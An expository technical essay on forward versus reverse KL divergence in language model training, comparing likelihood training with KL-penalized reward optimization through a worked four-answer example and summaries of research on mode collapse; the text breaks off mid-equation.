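# Mode-Covering and Mode-Seeking Objectives as Theories of What to Learn from Humans

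## What does each objective ask a model to learn from people?

Mode-covering and mode-seeking are two ways for one probability distribution to approximate another. A mode-covering approximation spreads over everything the target distribution contains, even if that means also covering what lies between. A mode-seeking approximation concentrates on one or a few high-probability regions of the target and leaves out the rest. Language model researchers use these terms for the two main ways of learning from human data. Likelihood training, which is mode-covering, adjusts a model to give the highest probability to text that people have written. Reward optimization, which is mode-seeking, adjusts a model so that its own outputs score highly on a record of human judgement. Most chatbots go through both, likelihood training first. In likelihood training, the model learns from what people do, in the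 proportions in which they do it, while in reward optimization it learns from what they approve of when asked to judge.

### A model as a distribution over responses

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt x, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A random draw picks one token, the program appends it to the text, and the computation starts again. The probability of a whole response y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

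π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

For each prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses. This distribution is too large to write out as a list. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the number of possible hundred-token texts at roughly 10⁴⁷⁰.

People also respond to the same prompt in different ways. The human distribution gives the probability of each possible human response, as recorded in the training data. Suppose someone asks for advice, people answer in four ways, and raters have scored each answer for quality. The figures are invented, and a real prompt would have far more than four answers.

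| Answer | Description | Share of people who give it | Raters' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Common and mediocre | 60% | 1 |
| B | Good | 30% | 2 |
| C | Rare and excellent | 9% | 3 |
| D | Rare and harmful | 1% | −5 |

### Two directions of divergence

Training needs a measure of how far the model is from its target. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is not symmetric, so there are two of them. With p for the target distribution and π for the model:

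Forward KL: KL(p‖π) = Σ_y p(y) log [p(y) / π(y)]

Reverse KL: KL(π‖p) = Σ_y π(y) log [π(y) / p(y)]

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the model and target distributions are identical, and positive otherwise. Forward KL averages over samples from the target, and it is infinite if the model gives zero probability to an output the target can produce. Reverse KL averages over the model's own samples, and it grows when the model produces outputs that the target rarely or never produces.

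If a model never gives the harmful answer D and moves D's 1% to C, its proportions across the four answers are 60/30/10/0. Its forward KL from the human distribution is infinite because people sometimes give D, but its reverse KL is only about 0.01. If a model instead keeps the human proportions among the four answers but puts 1% of its probability on a fifth answer that no person ever gives, its forward KL is about 0.01 and its reverse KL is infinite.

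The vocabulary of modes comes from variational inference, which replaces a distribution too complicated to compute with by a simpler one. Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, called reverse KL "zero-forcing" because the approximation has to be zero wherever the target is zero. As a result, the approximation tends to settle on one part of the target, which Minka called "mode-seeking". For forward KL, Minka adopted the word "inclusive" from Brendan Frey and colleagues. Later writers usually refer to the graphical account in Christopher Bishop's machine learning textbook.

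Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, applied the contrast to models that generate text and images. The argument starts from a human observer who judges how surprising each sample is, given the observer's sense of what naturally occurs. If that sense is accurate, the average surprise is −E_{y∼π}[log p(y)]. A model could minimize this by always producing the single most likely sample, so Huszár added a term that rewards variety, and the sum is the reverse KL. On this view, likelihood is the wrong objective for anyone who wants realistic samples, because a model trained on it that is too simple to match the data will cover all real behaviour but also produce things that never occur.

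In both of these works the target is the truth, or at least the data. Its quality is not in question, and the only issue is what to sacrifice when the approximation cannot match it. Minka concluded that "none of the approximations is inherently superior" and that the choice depends on which properties of the target one wants to preserve. The most probable answer in the human distribution is A, so a mode-seeking fit to that distribution would tend towards this mediocre answer. Reward optimization moves towards C because it has a different target.

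### Likelihood training

Maximizing the likelihood of human text is the same thing as minimizing the forward KL from the human distribution. With p now standing for the human distribution, the proof takes three lines:

KL(p‖π) = Σ_y p(y) log [p(y) / π(y)]

= Σ_y p(y) log p(y) − Σ_y p(y) log π(y)

= −H(p) − E_{y∼p}[log π(y)]

H(p) is the entropy of the human distribution, which measures how varied people's responses are. It depends only on people, so training the model cannot change it. The remaining term, the log loss, is the negative of the average log-probability that the model gives to human responses. Any change to the model that raises this average therefore lowers the forward KL by the same amount.

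Since the divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal, perfect likelihood training on the four answers returns 60/30/9/1. A model does worse if it overstates the probability of the popular answer or the excellent one. The logarithmic loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. Aboulalaâ concludes that high probability in a language model indicates that an answer is typical, not that it is correct.

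In practice, nobody observes the 60/30/9/1 split directly. Most prompts appear in the training text once or never, and a table of observed frequencies would give zero probability to every new sentence. A neural network avoids this problem by representing similar contexts in similar ways, so what people wrote in one context affects the probabilities in another. The model therefore estimates the proportions for a given prompt from many related prompts. Its outputs reflect these proportions only if the operator samples from the distribution without settings that favour likelier tokens.

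Developers use likelihood training at two stages. Pretraining applies it to a very large amount of text, much of it from the web. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies it to a smaller set of examples of the behaviour the developer wants. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, explain that the second stage is needed because predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They hired 40 contractors as labelers, collected written demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on them.

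SFT uses the same formula as pretraining, but the human distribution is different because the people producing it are trying to show good behaviour. If contractors asked for their best advice gave answer C half the time, a model with perfect SFT would also give C half the time. A developer can therefore keep forward KL and still get better answers by choosing whose behaviour goes into the training data and what instructions those people receive. Quality is then judged before training starts, and the model learns the proportions of answers in the resulting data.

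### Reward optimization

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) brings the judgement of quality into the training objective. It begins with comparisons. Labelers see several responses to one prompt and rank them, which Ouyang and colleagues had them do for about 33,000 prompts. The next step is to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number r(x, y), so that the numbers predict the labelers' preferences. The usual form passes the difference between two rewards through the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)):

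P(labeler prefers y to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

If the scores in the example are on this scale, raters prefer B to A in 73% of comparisons, C to A in 88%, and A to D in 99.8%. Fitting the reward model is also likelihood training, but the data are the labelers' choices instead of their writing. The formula does not include how many people would give an answer unprompted, but that number still has an indirect effect. Labelers can rank only the responses they see, and most of those came from the SFT model, so they seldom judge an answer that the model rarely gives.

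The last step is the optimization. The model writes responses to a further set of prompts (31,000 of them, with no human labels), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. A reward model is a fit to a limited number of rankings, however, and a language model under pressure to score well can drift into odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty for distance from the reference model, which is the model from which the optimization starts:

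maximize E_{y∼π}[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))

A large penalty strength β keeps the model near the reference model, and a small one lets the reward dominate. The model is the first argument of the KL term, so one can estimate the term from the model's own samples. In *Lecture 10* of a course on this stage of training, Lambert shows algebraically that the whole objective is also a reverse KL. Its target is the reward-tilted distribution, which is the reference model reweighted by the reward. This equivalence requires the penalty, which Lambert says several 2026 recipes omit, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3.

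Rewards and preferences can also be combined with forward KL. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, treat the choice of a target and the choice of a divergence as separate decisions. They describe earlier work that starts from a pretrained model's distribution, removes every text that breaks a rule (containing a curse word, for instance), and then fits a new model to what is left by forward KL. The target in that work expresses a preference, but the direction of the KL is the same as in likelihood training. Ouyang and colleagues mixed the two objectives in a single run. Reward optimization had made their model worse on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, and they recovered most of the lost performance by adding updates that raised the likelihood of pretraining text.

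The procedure succeeded in producing responses that raters liked. Labelers preferred the largest of the resulting models, called InstructGPT, to GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and they preferred even a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. These tests relied on the same kind of judgement that had supplied the reward. Labelers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, which suggests that the result did not merely reflect agreement among the original group. Still, Ouyang and colleagues state that the method aligns a model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and they do not claim to have captured "human values" more broadly.

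### What happens to the four answers

With β set to zero, the penalty disappears and only expected reward matters. Expected reward is an average of 1, 2, 3 and −5, weighted by the model's probabilities, so it can't exceed 3. Pure reward maximization therefore always chooses C. The table compares this solution with the human proportions and three lopsided models, and gives the log loss on human answers (lower is better) and the mean score from raters (higher is better).

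| Model's probabilities for A/B/C/D | Log loss on human answers | Mean rater score |
|---|---|---|
| 60/30/9/1 (human proportions) | 0.93 | 1.42 |
| 97/1/1/1 (nearly always mediocre) | 1.86 | 0.97 |
| 1/1/97/1 (nearly always excellent) | 4.19 | 2.89 |
| 1/1/1/97 (nearly always harmful) | 4.56 | −4.79 |
| 0/0/100/0 (always excellent) | infinite | 3.00 |

Log loss rates a model that nearly always gives the excellent answer far worse than one that nearly always gives the mediocre answer, and only slightly better than one that nearly always gives the harmful answer. The excellent model has a lower loss than the harmful one only because 9% of people give the excellent answer (C) and 1% give the harmful answer (D). If those shares were swapped, the harmful model would have the lower loss.

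In pure reward maximization, the fact that 60% of people gave answer A has no effect on the optimum. It would still be C if 99% had given A, or one in a thousand. In likelihood training, the 60% determines how often the model gives A, but not whether A is good advice, because the objective has no term for merit. Someone who asks the model what to do and follows its most frequent answer is assuming that the most common answer is the best one to follow.

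That person may be right. People who give answer A may have tried it and seen how it turned out, whereas the raters only compared texts. But A may also be common because it comes to mind first, or because nobody gets into trouble for saying it, and its share would be 60% in any of these cases. The raters' score of 3 for C is also open to doubt, since it is an opinion about a piece of text. For InstructGPT, such opinions came from a team of 40 contractors.

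## When does the direction of the divergence change what is learned?

If a model can match its target exactly, forward and reverse KL have the same optimum, because both are zero only at an exact match. If the target is the human distribution and the model can set all four probabilities freely, the best model under either divergence gives the four answers in the proportions 60/30/9/1.

Go and colleagues call a family of models well-specified when one of its members equals the target, and misspecified when none does. Every model in a misspecified family has some error, and forward and reverse KL weigh these errors differently, so the best model under one can be very different from the best model under the other.

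### One bell curve for two groups

Textbooks show the difference with a model that is too simple for the data. Suppose 70% of people hold positions clustered around −3 on a numerical scale and 30% hold positions around +3, with each cluster following a bell curve with variance 1. The model is a single bell curve, so only its mean and variance can be adjusted.

Under forward KL, the best bell curve has the same mean and variance as the whole population, as *Variational f-divergence Minimization* (2019) points out:

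Mean: 0.7 × (−3) + 0.3 × 3 = −1.2

Variance: 1 + 0.7 × 0.3 × 6² = 8.56

The spread within each group contributes 1 to the model's variance, and the six-point gap between the groups contributes the rest. The model's curve peaks at −1.2, where people are about a fifth as common as at −3. It puts 25% of its probability between −1 and +1, where only 2% of people fall.

Reverse KL averages over the model's own samples, so leaving a group out adds little to the divergence. If the model matches the majority's curve exactly, the density of people is about 0.7 times the model's wherever it produces samples, and the divergence is −log 0.7, or about 0.36. The divergence is −log 0.3, or about 1.20, for the minority's curve and about 0.95 for the broad curve that forward KL selects, so the majority's curve is the best fit. Training can still end on the minority's curve if it starts near +3, because small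 steps away from that curve raise the divergence.

*CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, proves the general rule for groups that do not overlap. If a model copies only one group, its total divergence is −log of that group's share plus the copy's divergence from the group itself. The total is lowest for the largest group if the model can copy all of them equally well. It can be lower for a smaller group if that group is much easier to copy. With a 70/30 split, the copy's divergence from its group has to be lower for the smaller group by more than log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

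Minimizing reverse KL does not always select one peak, however, because the objective rewards variety as well as probable outputs. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) fits a bell curve to a two-peaked target by minimizing reverse KL and shows that the result may look mode-covering. Whether this happens depends partly on the distance between the peaks. If the two groups were at −2 and +2, the broad curve with the population's mean and variance would have a reverse KL of about 0.26, compared with about 0.32 for the majority's own curve, so the broad curve would be the better fit by this measure.

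### Mode-seeking on human data

The four-answer example also has a misspecified version, in which the model must always give the same answer. Forward KL is then infinite for every choice, since people give all four. Reverse KL is −log of the chosen answer's share, which is 0.51 for A, 1.20 for B, 2.41 for C and 4.61 for D, so minimizing it selects A, the common and mediocre answer.

Mode-seeking on human data therefore relies on frequency more than likelihood training does. If 60% of people give answer A, a model trained by likelihood gives A 60% of the time, whereas under mode-seeking the same 60% is enough for the model to give A every time. Changing the direction of the divergence adds no information about which answer is good. Adding that information requires changing the target, for example with a reward.

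Strictly, the relevant share is that of each exact output. If people phrase A and B in a hundred equally common ways each and always phrase C identically, each version of A has a share of 0.6%, each version of B has 0.3%, and C has 9%. A model restricted to one exact text would then give C, but only because people always word it the same way.

One of three stances on the frequency of human answers is that the model should match it. When humans give answer A in 60% of cases, a developer who minimizes forward KL from the human distribution wants the model to do the same, and counts both 50% and 70% as errors.

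A second stance is that the most frequent behaviour is best. Minimizing reverse KL to the human distribution reflects this stance when the model cannot cover all human behaviour, as does always taking a model's most likely output. Researchers in imitation learning, which trains robots and other agents from demonstrations, have defended a similar view. In an example from *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019), the demonstrations of how to get past an obstacle have more than one mode. A learner that can represent only a bell curve of fixed width averages the modes under forward KL and drives into the obstacle. Under reverse KL, it learns one of the demonstrated modes. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) likewise accepts less variety than the expert shows to avoid behaviour that differs greatly from the demonstrations.

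The obstacle example is persuasive because every demonstrated route is safe. The learner can copy any route that competent people take, and it hardly matters how many of them take it. Answers in ordinary human text are not always good to copy. In the four-answer example, 60% of people give mediocre advice and 1% give harmful advice.

In *MixCE*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) nevertheless bring part of reverse KL into language modelling, with human text itself as the target. They had observed that likelihood-trained models sometimes produce text unlike anything a person would write. Their objective adds a term that scores the model's own samples by their probability under the human distribution, which they consider closer to how a person judges a text. This is a reasonable test of whether text seems human, but on the four answers the added term again favours A.

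The remaining stance is to treat frequency as a starting point and correct it with judgement. KL-penalized reward optimization does this when the reference model has learned human proportions. If the optimized model may give only one answer, the best choice is the one with the highest log(share) + score/β. With β = 1 that is B, at 0.80, ahead of C at 0.59 and A at 0.49, even though B is neither the most common answer nor the one raters like best. With β = 0.5 it is C.

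Developers seldom apply reverse KL directly to human text, partly for a practical reason. Forward KL needs only samples from the target, which a text corpus supplies. Reverse KL needs the target's probability for whatever the model writes, and nobody can look up how likely people were to write a given new paragraph. Physicists often have the opposite problem. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies systems with a known energy formula, which gives relative probabilities but no samples. Samplers for such systems have often relied on reverse KL and can miss the smaller modes. Reward optimization is similar to the physics case because the reference model and the reward model together can score any text.

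### Comparing directions on one target

SFT and RLHF models differ in both the target and the direction of the divergence. Go and colleagues separated the two in 2023 by holding the target fixed and varying only the divergence. In their method, f-DPG, the model generates samples, and each sample's reward is computed from the ratio of its probability under the target, p, to its probability under the model, π. For forward KL the reward is p/π, which is never negative and becomes very large when the model underproduces something. For reverse KL it is log(p/π), up to a constant, which becomes very negative when the model overproduces something.

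The experiments compared four divergences on thirteen tasks. Besides the two directions of KL divergence, they used total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far both distributions are from their average. The tasks included writing with positive sentiment, using a given word, mentioning men and women equally often, and summarizing articles without introducing new names. Most experiments used a small version of GPT-2, and the sentiment task was repeated with models of 127 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

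No divergence was best for every target. Reverse KL generally gave higher scores on the desired property and lower diversity than forward KL, and Jensen–Shannon was often a good compromise. On the sentiment task, training with reverse KL reduced reverse KL but not the other three measures. The differences between the divergences persisted in larger models, though even the largest was tiny by current standards.

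On the word-inclusion tasks, training with forward KL performed worst even when Go and colleagues measured success by forward KL. They suspect the cause is noise, since a rare sample with a huge ratio p/π can dominate a training step. An objective with a suitable minimum may therefore still be hard to minimize.

They also ran a test in which the target had the same architecture as the model. Under reverse KL, diversity fell sharply early in training, then recovered as the model spread to the rest of the target. Misspecification can't explain this temporary fall, because the model could represent the target.

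### Can a language model represent its target?

A bell curve fits two groups poorly because it has only two parameters, whereas language models have billions. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that the classic intuition about mode covering and mode seeking need not apply to language models. They fitted two kinds of model to a two-peaked target, using each direction of the divergence. The bell curve behaved as textbooks describe, but a more flexible model, with a separate probability for each outcome, recovered both peaks in either direction. They count large language models as flexible too, and conclude that lost diversity comes mainly from the target, which depends on the reward, the reference model and β.

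Dymetman (2026) argues in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that misspecification still matters. In the paper's setting, outputs that pass a check receive a reward of 1 and all others receive 0, as when a program marks answers to mathematics problems. A natural ideal is the filtered model, which removes every failing output from the reference model and rescales the rest, so that the passing outputs keep their relative frequencies. As β approaches zero, the reward-tilted distribution approaches this filtered model, but a language model may be unable to match it.

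Reproducing the filtered proportions is difficult because the model writes one token at a time. At each step, it has to compute how likely each possible next token is to lead to an output that passes the check, and for some quite simple checks, no model of this kind can do so. Memorizing a single passing output is easy, since it takes only one correct token at each position.

A small β then favors memorization. Between two available models, the penalized objective compares the difference in pass rates with β times the difference in KL from the reference model. As β shrinks, the model with the higher pass rate eventually scores higher, however small its advantage. In one of Dymetman's examples, three of five possible outputs pass. One candidate model passes 93% of the time and nearly matches the filtered proportions, while another passes 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on one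 output. The second candidate scores higher once β is small enough.

Dymetman then trained a model small enough for exact calculation. It writes sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence passes if its first and last tokens match, so nine of the 27 possible sequences pass. The reference model passes about 35% of the time. The trained model chooses each token using only the previous one, so it has no access to the first token when it chooses the last. It can still pass reliably by repeating one token throughout. At β = 0.2 it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences of identical tokens, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on just one of them. The filtered model gives the other six passing sequences a combined probability of about 49%.

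Within the same restricted family, the best forward-KL fit to the filtered model stayed much closer to that model's proportions, but it passed only about 39% of the time, barely better than the reference model. The collapsed model is better for someone who wants one correct answer, but neither is satisfactory for someone who wants the range of correct answers. Dymetman presents the collapse as a qualitative prediction about language models because the argument relies on observations about which distributions they learn easily.

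GX-Chen et al. and Dymetman agree on the mathematics but differ on how close a real model can get to its target. This probably depends on the target. A mild preference for polite wording requires small changes at many tokens, whereas an exact constraint on the whole text can require the model to predict how each sentence will end.

### Direction also changes the path

Even a model that can represent its target has to reach it, and developers usually stop before the divergence is zero. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, derived what one training step does when the model has an independent parameter for each response. With p for the target, π for the current model and η for the step size, the change in log π(y) is:

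Forward KL: η [p(y) − π(y)] + constant

Reverse KL: η π(y) [log(p(y)/π(y)) + KL(π‖p)] + constant

Suppose the model gives two answers equally often and the target probabilities are 99% and 1%. One gradient step with learning rate η shifts the log of the ratio between their probabilities by 0.98η under forward KL and by 2.30η under reverse KL. Reverse KL moves probability more than twice as fast here, even though the model can fit the target perfectly.

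Reverse KL also favours answers that are already common. Suppose a model gives three answers shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the target is 40%, 40% and 20%. The last two must each gain ten percentage points. With forward KL, a gradient step of size η raises both of their logits by 0.10η. With reverse KL, it raises the more common answer's logit by 0.113η and the rarer one's by 0.078η, even though the rarer answer's share has to double.

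Reverse KL's speed advantage depends on the starting point, because its step is multiplied by π(y), the answer's current probability. When the model starts at 99/1 and the target is 50/50, forward KL again shifts the log ratio by 0.98η, but reverse KL shifts it by only 0.09η. Reverse KL therefore lowers the probability of an answer the target lacks quickly, but is slow to raise the probability of an answer the model rarely gives.

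Tajwar and colleagues found in their experiments that methods that train on the model's own samples, or that explicitly lower the probability of bad responses, generally beat likelihood training on good responses. The advantage was clearest when the best responses were unlikely under the reference model, and it mostly vanished when they were already common. The researchers describe the more successful methods as mode-seeking, but these methods also use different data from likelihood training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the divergence's direction.

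*Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) illustrates the effect of training time more simply. In a toy problem with 1,000 tokens, forward and reverse KL gave different fits after 50 and 100 passes through the data but similar fits after 300. Real vocabularies are far larger (GPT-2's has about 50,000 tokens), so forward KL has to match a great many improbable tokens.

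Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher model's probabilities. In *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, Zucchet and Linderman (2026) separated the effect of the divergence from that of the source of the training text. They distilled three larger Qwen3 models into one with 0.6 billion parameters, using mathematics problems. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, whether the training text came from the student or the teacher. Training on the student's own text raised entropy slightly, an effect two to three times smaller than that of the divergence. Each result comes from a single training run, but the pattern was the same for all three teachers.

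They also proved that near the target the two directions produce almost the same training step, so a difference has to come from a student that starts far away or cannot get close. For a language model that has converged under forward KL, they derived an exact relation, averaged over the training data:

entropy of student = entropy of teacher + remaining forward KL

The same relation holds for the single bell curve. Its entropy exceeds the population's by about 0.47, which is also its forward KL from the population. In pretraining, the implicit teacher is the human distribution, and the relation implies that the model's entropy should equal its log loss. Zucchet and Linderman found that this holds closely for OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. When these models differ from human text, they tend to spread probability onto things people would not write, as the bell curve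 does between the two groups.

Supervised fine-tuning then reduced the entropy of the same models, even though it also minimizes forward KL. The fine-tuning examples were less varied than the pretraining text, and the models learned to match them.

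## How much does reward optimization still depend on frequency?

Reward optimization usually starts from a model that has already learned how often humans give each answer, and the KL penalty keeps the result close to that model. Human frequency therefore still affects the outcome, by an amount that depends on the penalty strength β and the differences in reward. When two answers have the same reward, their relative probability depends only on frequency.

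### The target behind the penalty

For a single prompt, the penalized objective is:

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y) log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The product π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) does not sum to 1 over all answers. Dividing it by its sum, Z, gives the reward-tilted distribution π*:

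π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting π* into the objective leaves two terms:

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

Z does not depend on the model being trained, so any change that raises J lowers the reverse KL to π*, and J is highest when the model equals π*. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) contains a similar short proof.

If the reference model in the four-answer example has the human proportions and β is 1, Z is 5.66 and the highest possible J is log 5.66, or 1.73. A model that keeps the human proportions has no penalty and a J of 1.42, so its reverse KL from the target is 0.31. A model that always gives C gets the full reward of 3, but its penalty is 2.41, so its J is only 0.59.

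*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same target with a Lagrange multiplier. This derivation shows that, at the optimum, r(y) − β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] has the same value for every answer. If one answer had a higher value, moving a little probability to it would raise J. With β = 1, the common value is 1.73. For C, the reward is 3, and the rise in its probability from 9% to 32% subtracts 1.27. For A, the reward is 1, and the fall in its probability from 60% to 29% adds 0.73.

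| Penalty strength β | A (common, mediocre) | B (good) | C (rare, excellent) | D (rare, harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward (human proportions) | 60% | 30% | 9% | 1% |
| 5 | 54% | 33% | 12% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 29% | 39% | 32% | 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 29% | 64% | under 0.001% |
| 0.25 | 0.2% | 6% | 94% | under 0.001% |
| 0.1 | under 0.001% | 0.02% | over 99.9% | under 0.001% |

At β = 1, the harmful answer has almost disappeared, but the mediocre answer is still nearly as common as the excellent one. At β = 0.1, how often humans gave each answer hardly matters.

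### The reference model as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula for π* as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence from the reward, and the reward-tilted distribution π* is the posterior. Training approximates this posterior by minimizing a reverse KL divergence, as in variational inference.

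One can also sample from the posterior by drawing an answer from the reference model, keeping it with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward, and drawing again if it is rejected. The kept answers follow the reward-tilted distribution exactly. At β = 1, this keeps every C answer, 37% of B answers, 14% of A answers and about one in 3,000 D answers. The 29% for A is therefore the probability that an answer drawn from the human distribution is A, given that it was kept. It is not the probability that A is the best advice, because the prior describes what people write and contains no beliefs about quality.

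If the reward model fits the logistic formula for raters' choices, the evidence can also be read as preference odds, since exp(r(y) − r(y′)) is the odds that a rater prefers y to y′. Raters prefer C to A with odds of 7.4 to 1, and C is 0.15 times as common as A. The product, 1.1, is the ratio of C to A in the target at β = 1. For other values of β, the preference odds are raised to the power 1/β, so a β of 0.5 counts each judgement twice and a β of 0.001 counts it a thousand times. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise describes a strong penalty as a modest update and a weak one as treating the observation as "absolute truth". Treating a judgement as absolute truth may be reasonable when a program has checked the answer to a sum, but it is harder to justify for the opinions of 40 contractors.

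Bayes' rule does not determine β, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view gives limited guidance on such settings. They argue that its main use is to separate defining the desired distribution from approximating it. A model can fail at either step. Dymetman's small model failed at approximation, since its target distribution contained all nine passing sequences. The influence of frequency is part of how the target is defined, so a perfect optimizer would reproduce it. Korbak and colleagues also argue that a language model should not give only its best answer even if the reward is perfect, but other researchers dispute this.

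The equivalence is exact only for the penalized objective at its optimum. Instead of using a penalty, developers often stop training early, once the model has moved a certain distance from the reference. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with early stopping, and says it is doubtful that the formal result applies to early stopping.

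### What frequency is worth in reward

GX-Chen and colleagues compare any two answers by taking the ratio of their target probabilities, in which Z cancels:

log [π*(y₁) / π*(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / β

In this equation, β determines how much reward is needed to offset a difference in frequency. If one answer is ten times as common as another under the reference model, the rarer answer needs β log 10, or about 2.3β, more points of reward to offset the difference. At β = 1, this means raters must prefer the rarer answer in 91% of comparisons, but at β = 0.001 they need to prefer it in only 50.06%.

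The same equation gives the value of β at which two answers become equally likely. In the four-answer example, A is the most probable answer when β is above 1.44, B when it is between 0.83 and 1.44, and C when it is below 0.83. GX-Chen and colleagues say the true role of β is to set the balance between common, lower-reward answers and rare, higher-reward ones.

Small values of β make the target extremely sensitive to the reward. If two answers are equally common under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, setting β = 0.001 makes the higher-reward answer e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, times as likely as the other. Yet under the logistic formula, raters would prefer that answer in only 52.5% of comparisons.

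Values this small are common. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used β = 0.001, and that DAPO, a later training algorithm, has no penalty. Even a larger β can have a weak effect if developers periodically replace the reference model with the latest trained model. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) shows that a series of such rounds is equivalent to one round against the original reference with a different penalty strength. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β), so ten rounds at β = 1 equal one round at β = 0.1. In the example, that raises C from 32% to over 99.9%.

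Frequency can still matter at β = 0.001 when responses are long, because the probabilities of whole texts vary enormously. If each token in one text is twice as likely under the reference model as its counterpart in another, the first text is about 10⁴³ times as likely after 144 tokens, which is enough to offset a reward gap of about 0.1. But the more likely text may be the one with more predictable wording, not the one with the advice that most people would give.

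A larger penalty also doesn't necessarily preserve everything the reference model could do. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model until its score on held-out competition problems peaked, then used that version as the new reference and continued training with different penalty weights, β. With β at 0.1 or below, the score eventually declined. With β = 1, it didn't decline, but it didn't improve either. Raising β greatly reduced the reverse KL from the reference model, but the forward KL fell much more slowly, which suggests that the trained model had stopped using some of the reference model's solutions. The score held up better when the researchers added one correct answer from the reference model to each batch of attempts at a problem.

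### Ties between good answers

When two answers have the same reward, the reward term in GX-Chen and colleagues' equation is zero, so their ratio in the target is the same as in the reference model for any β. If raters had given B a score of 3, the same as C, the probabilities of A and D would go to zero as β approaches zero, but B and C would keep their ratio of 30 to 9. The model would then give B 77% of the time and C 23%. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* states the general result that all answers with the same reward keep their relative proportions from the reference model.

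Ties are rare with a reward model, which gives almost every text a slightly different score, but common with pass-or-fail rewards like those in Dymetman's paper. When an unusual proof and a standard one both pass, the unusual one stays as rare relative to the standard one as it was before training. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that more exploration cannot change this, because the rarity is part of the optimum.

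They tested the case of equal rewards on Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters. They prompted the model to pick 1 or 2 at random, with equal probability. Either number in the right format earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. Across a range of penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary training runs ended with the model giving only one of the numbers. In most runs that number was 1, which the original model already favoured.

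This outcome is more extreme than the target. If the original model gave 1 twice as often as 2, the optimum would keep that ratio and would not drop 2 altogether. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on the path of training. For a model with a separate parameter for each outcome and no penalty, they derive:

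d/dt log [p_i / p_j] = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

Here p is an outcome's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the model's average reward. Two correct outcomes have the same advantage, but the more common one has the larger p, so its lead grows. Suppose that initially 40% of a model's responses are the number 1, 20% are the number 2, and 40% are invalid. The equation predicts that by the time invalid responses have fallen to 1%, 88% of responses will be 1 and 11% will be 2. The ratio of 1s to 2s will have grown from 2:1 to 8:1, even though both earn the same reward.

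A KL penalty pulls the ratio back towards two to one, but only weakly when β is small. GX-Chen and colleagues describe where training would end if it reached the optimum, while Sinha and colleagues describe what happens on the way there. Both effects favour the answer that was more common at the start. To correct this, Sinha and colleagues divide each outcome's reward by its frequency among the current samples, which leads to probabilities proportional to reward, so equally good outcomes become equally likely.

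### A forward-KL penalty is not forward-KL training

Some developers have tried to preserve variety by reversing the penalty, so that the objective becomes E_π[r] − β KL(π_ref‖π). This may seem to turn reward optimization into a mode-covering method. GX-Chen and colleagues show that it instead leads to a different target:

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

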